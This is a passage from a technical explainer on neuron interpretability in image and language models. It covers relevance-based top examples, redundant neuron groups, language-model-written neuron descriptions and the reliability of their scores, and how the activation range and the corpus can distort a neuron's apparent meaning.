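Here $R(x \mid y)$ is the channel's relevance to output $y$ on image $x$. This formula includes the output, unlike the one for an ordinary top example, so one neuron can have a different example for each label.

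Suppose the toy network also computes a clothing score, max(0, A − 5B). The zebra is still A's most relevant training image for the zebra score. For the clothing score, the zebra gives 2.5 − 5 × 0.6 = −0.5, which becomes zero, so A has no relevance on that image. The striped truck also scores zero. The striped shirt scores 1.4, which makes it A's most relevant example for clothing, although the zebra and the truck both activate A more strongly.

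Ranking images by relevance instead of activation can change what a channel appears to do. Achtibat and colleagues examined one channel of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. The images that activated it most showed brightly coloured cars, and fruit and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. The three classes for which it was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile, and the network apparently used the pattern to recognise reptile scales. On its most relevant image, an alligator, the channel ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the relevance. It hardly mattered on the image that activated it most, an ambulance, where it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%.

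Another channel, in a different version of VGG-16, responded most strongly to thin white lines such as whiskers and spider webs. The images where it was most relevant to the output were mostly photographs of safes, whistles, mops and can openers with watermark text on them. The network was using the watermarks as clues to these labels, which a user who saw only a spider web would have had no reason to suspect.

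Relevance can also be negative. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons supported the correct label, while a channel for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, the signs were mostly reversed. You could not tell from a high activation in any of these channels which label it supported.

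Achtibat and colleagues found that the examples chosen by relevance and by activation overlapped by less than 30% across the VGG-16 layers they compared. This shows that the choice matters, but not which set explains the network better. They also asked participants, 25 for each explanation method, to judge whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. People given relevance maps and relevance-ranked examples recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time, compared with 75% and 53% for the next best method. However, the competing methods showed only maps, so the study can't separate the benefit of ranking examples by relevance from the benefit of showing examples. Participants also rated the explanations that combined relevance maps with examples the least clear.

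Ranking by relevance makes the search take more compute, because every input in the corpus needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. If the search covers several possible outputs, each input needs a separate backward pass for each output.

### How many neurons share the work

Naming one neuron makes the most sense if it contributed much more than the others. Arora and colleagues measured how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used relevance propagation to rank the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the other MLP neurons to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

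The measure $m$ was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. Faithfulness compares $m$ for the kept set of neurons, $C$, with $m$ for the full model, $M$, and for a model with every neuron ablated, $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\bar m(C) - \bar m(\varnothing)}{\bar m(M) - \bar m(\varnothing)}$$

The bars denote averages over the test sentences. If the average were 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.8 for the model that keeps only the chosen neurons, faithfulness would be (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.94. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which ablates the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. If the chosen set is complete, the remaining neurons should do no better than the fully ablated model.

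About 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each token, so the secretaries example, with six tokens including an opening marker, has about 2.75 million candidates. Although 200 is a tiny fraction of these, a user who sees the top example for just one neuron sees only a small part of what made the model choose "have".

The count also depends on the model and on which units are counted. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to account for just half of the same kind of behaviour in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Earlier work had counted the numbers in an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead counted the activations inside the layer and found that the required set was about 100 times smaller. They use this result to argue that neurons can be as useful a unit as sparse autoencoder features.

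Some individual neurons matter a great deal. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers. Rescaling one neuron's activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. If an explanation named this neuron, there would be good evidence that the neuron affected the output.

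But even the right neuron can have an uninformative top example. On 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that, 99.9% of the time, contributed more to a randomly chosen sum ending in 1 than to another random sum. Yet the description that Choi and colleagues' system had generated from text that strongly activated this neuron was about the word "and" before lists. Someone who asked why the model answered "41" might see a sentence containing a list.

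### Neurons that can replace one another

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that mattered, because other neurons may have the same effect on the output. Suppose the toy network had an exact copy of neuron A, and labelled an image "zebra" whenever the score exceeded 1. The new photograph would score 5.1. Removing either neuron would lower the score to 2.1 and leave the label unchanged, but removing both would lower it to −0.9, and the network would no longer label the photograph "zebra".

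Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found this kind of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10 million prompts through the model, used activation times gradient to pick the five most important neurons in each layer for each prompt, and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together. After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel.

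To measure what the group did, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after removing it. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for original probabilities $p$ and altered probabilities $q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $t$. The divergence is zero if nothing changes, and it grows as the altered model gives less probability to the tokens that the original favoured. If the original model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.053 means that the token's probability fell to about 95%, and a divergence of 4.99 means that it fell to about 0.7%.

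On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Shilov and colleagues also removed nearly all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, keeping only the original six and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053, so these ten neurons were enough to preserve most predictions when the other layers were left intact.

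Removing any one of the six neurons barely changed the divergence. Shilov and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts, after removing all the other neurons in those layers except the four general ones. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with none. With only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, it was 0.68, but the other five could make up for its absence.

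This is a serious problem for explanations that name one neuron. Someone who ablated the six neurons individually would conclude that none of them affected the word "essential". Someone who picked the neuron that works best alone would show the top example for the one in layer 14, although the output would have been almost the same without it. Because the group affected the output, the explanation should name the group and show examples for several of its members. Ablating the leading candidates together as well as separately would reveal such a group.

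Redundancy varies between groups. Shilov and colleagues also found a group of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing one particular neuron from that group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so naming a single neuron can be justified for this kind of output.

The four general-purpose neurons can mislead the user in a different way. Three of them are among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded from their analysis of the chat model because those neurons were active on every task and at many tokens. Such a neuron can contribute a lot to an output without giving the user any information specific to that output, so it helps to compare a neuron's contribution with its usual contribution on other inputs.

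Shilov and colleagues then measured how often small groups of this kind account for part of a prediction. They tested groups of at most 128 neurons on about 10 million new prompts, and counted a prompt as covered if one group passed three tests in the same set of one or more layers:

- Removing the group gave a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the general-purpose ones, also gave at least 0.7.
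- Keeping only the group and the general-purpose neurons in those layers gave at most 0.2.

For 10.3% of the prompts, one of their small groups accounted for what the MLP neurons in at least one layer contributed to the next token. The rest of the model kept running, so the group may not explain the whole prediction. The share fell to 8.7% when one group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Many of the other prompts may also depend on small groups that the search missed, partly because it looked only at the last token of each prompt.

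In a smaller version of the experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared ways of choosing the neurons. Activation times gradient produced groups that covered 9.94% of prompts. They did not try relevance propagation, which might have done better. Choosing the most active neurons produced groups that covered 2.72%, slightly less than the 2.91% covered by a baseline in which neurons were shuffled at random between the groups within each layer.

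## Describing a neuron from its examples and scoring the description

When neuron A is chosen for its contribution, the user sees a photograph of a zebra in grass but can't tell from it which part the neuron responds to. Someone still has to turn the photograph into a short description, such as "responds to stripes". A description is easier to check than a photograph because it implies which other inputs should activate the neuron.

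### From examples to a description

Neuron A computes max(0, 3 · stripes + grass − 1). Someone who didn't know this formula could approximate it by experiment.

They would start by comparing several top examples. The zebra image by itself fits "stripes", "grass", "animals" and "zebras" equally well. The next images on A's list are the striped truck (2.0) and the striped shirt (1.4), and stripes are the only thing all three images share.

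The next step is to find the part of each example that produced the activation. Covering the zebra's stripes reduces A's activation from 2.5 to 0, while covering the grass reduces it only to 1.7. For text, one would highlight the tokens on which the neuron is active.

Near-misses, which are inputs that resemble the top examples but leave the neuron inactive, help rule out the remaining alternatives. The horse is in grass and has four legs, like the zebra, but A outputs 0 for it, so "animals in grass" is wrong. A random inactive image, such as an empty road, would have ruled out almost no descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes near-misses in its tests of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each feature, it collects up to 50 texts on which that feature is inactive but a similar feature is active.

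The real test is to predict activations on new inputs. Here someone has used "responds to stripes" to predict A's activation on a scale from 0 to 10:

| New image | Stripes | Grass | Prediction | Neuron A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deckchair on sand | 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tabby cat on a lawn | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Faded striped mattress | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description works for the deckchair and the road. It predicts the same activation for the cat and the mattress, although A is active only on the cat. "Responds to stripes, but to faint ones only if there is also grass" would be more accurate.

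To explain an output, the most important input to test is the user's own. On the photograph of the half-hidden zebra, A's activation is 1.5. Covering the stripes reduces it to 0. Covering the grass reduces it by two thirds, to 0.5, whereas covering the grass in the top example reduced the activation by only about a third. A user who reads that A "responds to stripes" would not learn how much the grass mattered in this photograph.

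### How well people predict activations from examples

Several experiments have measured how much people learn about a neuron from its top examples. They compare photographs with synthetic feature visualizations, which are images constructed to activate a neuron strongly. The method begins with random pixels, as in Erhan and colleagues' work, and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the activation:

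$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The result often looks like noise, so newer versions add rules that favour natural-looking pictures. One such rule shifts and rotates the image slightly between steps, which removes patterns that work only at one exact position. The argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes the activation. A photograph of a dog nearly always contains both an eye and a face, whereas a synthetic image might contain only the eye. The argument against them is that the added rules also affect the picture, so it may not show what the network itself responds to.

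Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well example images help people predict what activates a channel in Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% when the reference images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic. Without reference images, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

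A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One that strongly activates the channel | 73% | 64% |
| Nine that strongly activate it and nine that activate it least | 91% | 72% |

The top row most closely matches an explanation that shows the user a single top example. If people either know the answer or guess, 73% accuracy means that they knew it in 46% of the trials, compared with in 82% when they saw 18 photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions, which is a reason to also show users some examples that don't activate the neuron.

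These figures are close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images.

The same group then gave people the harder task of predicting the effect of covering part of an image. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square over part of it. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The 323 participants, who were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

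People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess that the main object mattered. With nine reference images, accuracy rose only to between 66% and 68%. Accuracy was similar for photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important region. The two lead researchers also took the test, and scored 73% with photographs and 62% without reference images.

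The photographs in this study came from the network's training set, so they were very close to what a user of the method would see. They added about seven percentage points. Top examples seem to help people much more with recognising another image that strongly activates a neuron than with finding which part of an image is responsible. Explaining a single output depends on knowing that part, so the explanation should mark it in both the example and the user's image.

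Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found no sign that larger networks are easier to understand, although in principle they have more neurons and could use a separate one for each concept. They repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all of them, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

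For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder by choosing new photographs with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Top examples evidently reveal little about a neuron's weaker activations.

### Descriptions written by language models

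Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $1.6 million.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the people with GPT-4 and applied the method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. It has three steps:

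1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then reads only the description and some test excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
3. A program compares the predictions with the true activations.

The result is the simulation score, which is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$ over all the tokens in the test excerpts:

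$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they are no help. For the four new images in the toy example, the predictions from "responds to stripes" score 0.89, which is high for a description that leaves out grass and wrongly predicts some activation on the mattress.

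OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, much as the horse helps to correct "animals in grass".

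OpenAI also warned that these descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron does next. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "responds to full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, applied the same idea to every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they gave a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between 10 and 20 top examples with the most active tokens marked, and it wrote 25 candidate descriptions. To score the candidates, they used a simulator, which was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they had trained to predict activations from descriptions. They tested each candidate on 25 new excerpts, of which 20 strongly activated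 the neuron and 5 were random, and kept the best one. They generated and scored descriptions separately for each neuron's positive and negative activations.

One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to have several candidate descriptions. Its top examples include a legal notice in capital letters, a Russian answer about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The description "terms from technical information or official documentation" scored only 0.01, although it sounds reasonable for such a list. Another description, "word fragments such as 'ab', 'stab' and 'LAB'", scored 0.86. The legal notice contains "ABLE" and the Italian sentence contains "stabilito", so the excerpts' topics were irrelevant.

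On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description after seeing its score. These scores depend heavily on the simulator. When an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct made the predictions from the same descriptions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151 for the descriptions by Bills and colleagues, but the two projects used different models, texts and simulators, so the gap doesn't show that Llama's neurons are easier to describe than GPT-2 XL's.

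The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Choi and colleagues point out that they mostly used top examples to write and score the descriptions, so a description may not fit the weaker activations that neurons often have when they contribute to an output.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced faster tests in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads the description and a text, and decides whether the neuron is active anywhere in that text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

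A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of correct items answered yes} + \text{share of incorrect items answered no}\big)$$

In detection, the correct items are the texts on which the neuron is active. Guessing scores 0.5. In the toy example, neuron A is active on the deckchair and the cat. Someone relying on "responds to stripes" would say yes to both, wrongly say yes to the mattress, and say no to the road, which scores ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. The mistake about the mattress lowers the detection score more than the simulation score.

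The two tests can give the same description different scores. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "press" only in sports reports. The description "the word 'press'" would score well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token in every active text. It would score badly on detection if the inactive texts included instructions to press a button. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

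With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $680 by fuzzing and about $590 by detection, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. To check the scores against human judgement, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well the descriptions of 81 features fitted particular texts. The scores' rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

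All three scores test descriptions of what activates a neuron, so a good score is not evidence that the neuron affected an output. Paulo and colleagues also devised intervention scoring, which tests a description of the neuron's effects. It changes a feature's activation while the model generates text, then measures whether another language model assigns the description a higher probability given that text. One feature made the model write words associated with reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated it. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. If nobody can find a good description of a neuron's top examples, it may be worth describing its effects instead.

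### How far to trust a score

A high score might reflect how the test was built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating excerpts were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. A rule that ignored the description and answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that took the test, which read the descriptions, reached 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program that made them. A rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

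The simulation scores of Bills and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their test sets mix excerpts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones, so a simulator can score well by recognising which excerpts are which, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. The published files list the five strongest excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout those five excerpts and none in the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the excerpts in this order, so it couldn't have used the rule, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.16 means little on such a test.

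Chen then built a fairer test from ordinary web text, cutting the excerpts so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 and 0.013 respectively. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best score a rule can achieve without the description. In a test with one scorer and 49 features, there was no clear evidence that the shortcuts had changed which features scored highest.

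A separate problem is that the same feature can get a very different score when somebody repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored sparse autoencoder features of two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

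Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score from one run to the next. If these were 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC would be 0.75, which counts as good. Anything below 0.5 counts as poor. For the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the results were:

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
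|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation scores varied so much between draws of examples from the same corpus that they were almost useless for telling features apart. The top ten features by simulation score on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. The choice of draw accounted for 59% of the variance in this model's simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Some of the variation between corpora may be genuine, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain the variation between draws from the same corpus.

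Fuzzing scores changed even when the description was reworded without changing its meaning. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, although the two studies used different models and set-ups.

Averaging scores over many features hid most of this instability, but an average is little help to someone explaining one output with one neuron. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several random draws before relying on the scores. Anyone who shows a user a single description could do the same and report the range of scores.

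### Testing a description by writing new text

A more direct test is to write new text that fits the description and see whether it activates the neuron. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used this test to train a model that describes sparse autoencoder features. The model receives the feature's direction, without any top examples, and writes several candidate descriptions. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate $e$, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts $T_e$ produces:

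$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a(t)$$

Training then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the best candidate and less likely to write ones like a lower-scoring candidate. He and his colleagues preferred rejected candidates that scored fairly close to the best, because the model learns finer distinctions from them. They ran two rounds of this training, with new candidates for the second.

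They had another model write text from the final descriptions and measured how often the text activated the feature. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 58%, compared with 56% for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% for those by GPT-5 and 34% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 46%, 40%, 39% and 21%, in the same order.

In one failure, GPT-5 described a Llama-3.1-8B feature as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A language model given this description wrote "The analyst checks the figures twice before she signs the report", which contains two such verbs, but the feature's activation was zero. The model from He and colleagues described the same feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with invented titles such as "The Dog Hates Mondays" produced an activation of 12.4, about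 four times the strongest that Neuronpedia had stored for that feature. GPT-5's description fits the word "Hates" but is far too broad.

The new description may be too narrow. Because the score takes the maximum over several texts, a description gets full credit if one of those texts strongly activates the feature, even if the description leaves out other things that activate it. The film titles show that "Hates" in a title is enough to activate this feature, but not that the title is necessary. One could test this with the near-miss "She hates Paris" in an ordinary sentence.

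## When the strongest example misrepresents the neuron

The training example that most strongly activates a neuron can still mislead the user about what the neuron did on their input. The neuron may respond to something else at lower activations, or the top example from a different corpus might have suggested a different meaning. Even random units can have top examples that look meaningful. And if two things always appear together in ordinary photographs, those photographs can't show which one the neuron responds to.

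### Most of a neuron's effect comes from weaker activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They ablated every channel of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, one at a time by setting its activation to zero, and recorded what changed on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The impact of neuron $k$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

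$$I_k(x, y) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x, y) - \Delta L_k(x, y)}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{Acc}$ is positive if the network gets the image right only with the neuron, negative if it is right only without the neuron, and zero otherwise. $\Delta L$ is the difference the neuron makes to the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. Both are fractions of the network's total over all the images, and a positive impact means the neuron helped.

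Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that comes from the $n$ images that activate it most:

$$\text{Top Impact} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N}$$

Here $r_1$ is the size of the neuron's impact on its top example, $r_2$ the size of its impact on the next strongest, and so on through all $N$ images. These sizes ignore sign, so an image counts whether the neuron helped or hurt. Suppose there are ten images, and a neuron has an impact of 3 on its top example and 1 on each of the others. The top 10% of images then accounts for 3/12, or 25%, of its impact. If the neuron had an equal impact on every image, the top 10% would account for 10%.

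The averages for ResNet-50 were:

| Images included, from the strongest down | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top half | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images matters eight to nine times as much as an average image, but there are so few of them that more than 99.7% of the neuron's effect occurs on other images. The image a user wants explained will almost always be one of these other images. Ablating the neuron to its average activation instead of to zero might have given somewhat different figures.

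A neuron's strongest example can mislead because weaker activations may come from something different, not just fainter versions of the same thing. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation ranges of some neurons into eight equal intervals and examined the labels of the images in each. Neuron 140, in the last group of layers, responded to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If neuron 136 helped the network label a photograph of a dog, the user would probably see a winter sports scene as its top example.

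La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such changes systematically. They extended a labelling method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. The original method uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "plane" or "sky". It takes the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and chooses the concept that overlaps with them most. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

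$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|}$$

where $M$ is the set of pixels where the neuron is strongly active and $S$ is the set marked with the concept. If $M$ has 100 pixels, $S$ has 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5.

La Rosa and colleagues split each neuron's activations into five ranges and found the best label for each range, allowing combinations such as "sky OR blue". In the highest range alone, about 31% of the neurons were polysemantic, but across all five ranges about 85% were.

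The 85% probably overstates how many distinct roles neurons have. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that some activation ranges get much the same labels for most neurons, usually combinations of colours and backgrounds. It investigated these labels using networks with random weights and concluded that they describe "unspecialized" activations, which have no specific role. Even so, hiding the lower activations from the rest of the network changed its predictions about as much as hiding the highest ones, so weaker activations matter to the output even though some are hard to describe.

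If the user's input activates the neuron much less than the top example does, the example may misrepresent the neuron's response to that input. Anyone who shows a top example should therefore give both activations. They can also sample images from the whole activation range, including several with activations close to that of the user's input. Dividing the range into intervals of equal width, like the eight above, leaves very few images in the top intervals. Intervals with equal numbers of images avoid this, but most of them cover weak activations.

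Even a training example that activates the neuron about as strongly as the user's image can mislead. In the toy network, the photograph of the half-hidden zebra gives neuron A an activation of 1.5, and the training image with the closest activation is the striped shirt, at 1.4. The shirt reaches that level with strong stripes and no grass, while the photograph has fainter stripes and a lot of grass. Finding out what activated the neuron in the user's image still requires covering parts of that image.

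### Describing the whole range with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng propose replacing the single phrase that usually describes a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. It predicts the neuron's activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum for neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. An image that certainly shows a ski, and nothing else on the list, would get a predicted activation of 2.60, and adding a snowmobile would raise it to 5.38. Something that activates the neuron less strongly can have a smaller weight, whereas a phrase based on the top examples would leave it out.

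The probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. A regression then finds weights that predict the neuron's activations, including weak ones, on 70% of the images. To keep the sum readable, a search adds one concept at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another concept would barely improve the predictions.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the weighted sums on 10,000 other images, without favouring those that strongly activated the neuron. For neurons in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, the predictions based on SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which used a single phrase. They also replaced each neuron's true activation with the predicted one and measured how closely the network's loss matched the original. Perfect predictions would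 score 1, and predicting the neuron's average activation every time would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.073 and the best earlier method 0.022.

The sums describe these neurons better than single phrases do, but still miss most of what the neurons contribute. The sums kept their advantage when Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions with a different kind of model. That test matters because part of the original advantage might have come from using one version of SigLIP to write the descriptions and another to test them.

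People can also manipulate which examples activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng hope that descriptions of the neuron's whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate.

### The corpus can change the apparent meaning

The same neuron can seem to detect different things depending on which corpus its top examples come from. Neuron B in the toy network responds to both grass and wheels. Its top examples would all contain wheels in a corpus of city streets, and grass in a corpus of meadows. Two people who searched different corpora would describe the neuron differently, and neither would have reason to doubt their description.

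Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this happens in a real language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, represents a sentence as a list of numbers, and they treated each number in the final list as a neuron. These are not the MLP neurons described earlier. The sentences came from four datasets:

- questions that people had asked on the website Quora
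- pairs of questions and sentences that might answer them
- Wikipedia
- books

Annotators read the sentences from a dataset that most strongly activated a neuron and noted any pattern they shared. A neuron could appear to represent a single, simple concept in one dataset, but its top sentences from another dataset often suggested a different one. The annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Weighted combinations of neurons could also appear to represent different concepts in different datasets.

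This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English, and partly because of how BERT arranges sentences. If each sentence's list of numbers is a point in space, sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together, and each dataset forms a cloud of points. A neuron's top examples lie at one edge of the cloud. They are often neighbours, so they have something in common, but the edge of another dataset's cloud is elsewhere and contains different sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues also suggest that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

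Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in an image network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They labelled 123 of its neurons with the method from *Network Dissection*, first using a collection of annotated images called ADE20k and then another called Pascal. For 60 neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs of labels differed only in wording, such as "bus" and "autobus".

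Much of this may be because the two collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so a neuron that responds to dogs has far fewer of them to respond to in ADE20k. Some labels were also poor matches to begin with. "Pool table" had an overlap score of only 0.069 for neuron 239, which still passed the method's usual threshold of 0.04.

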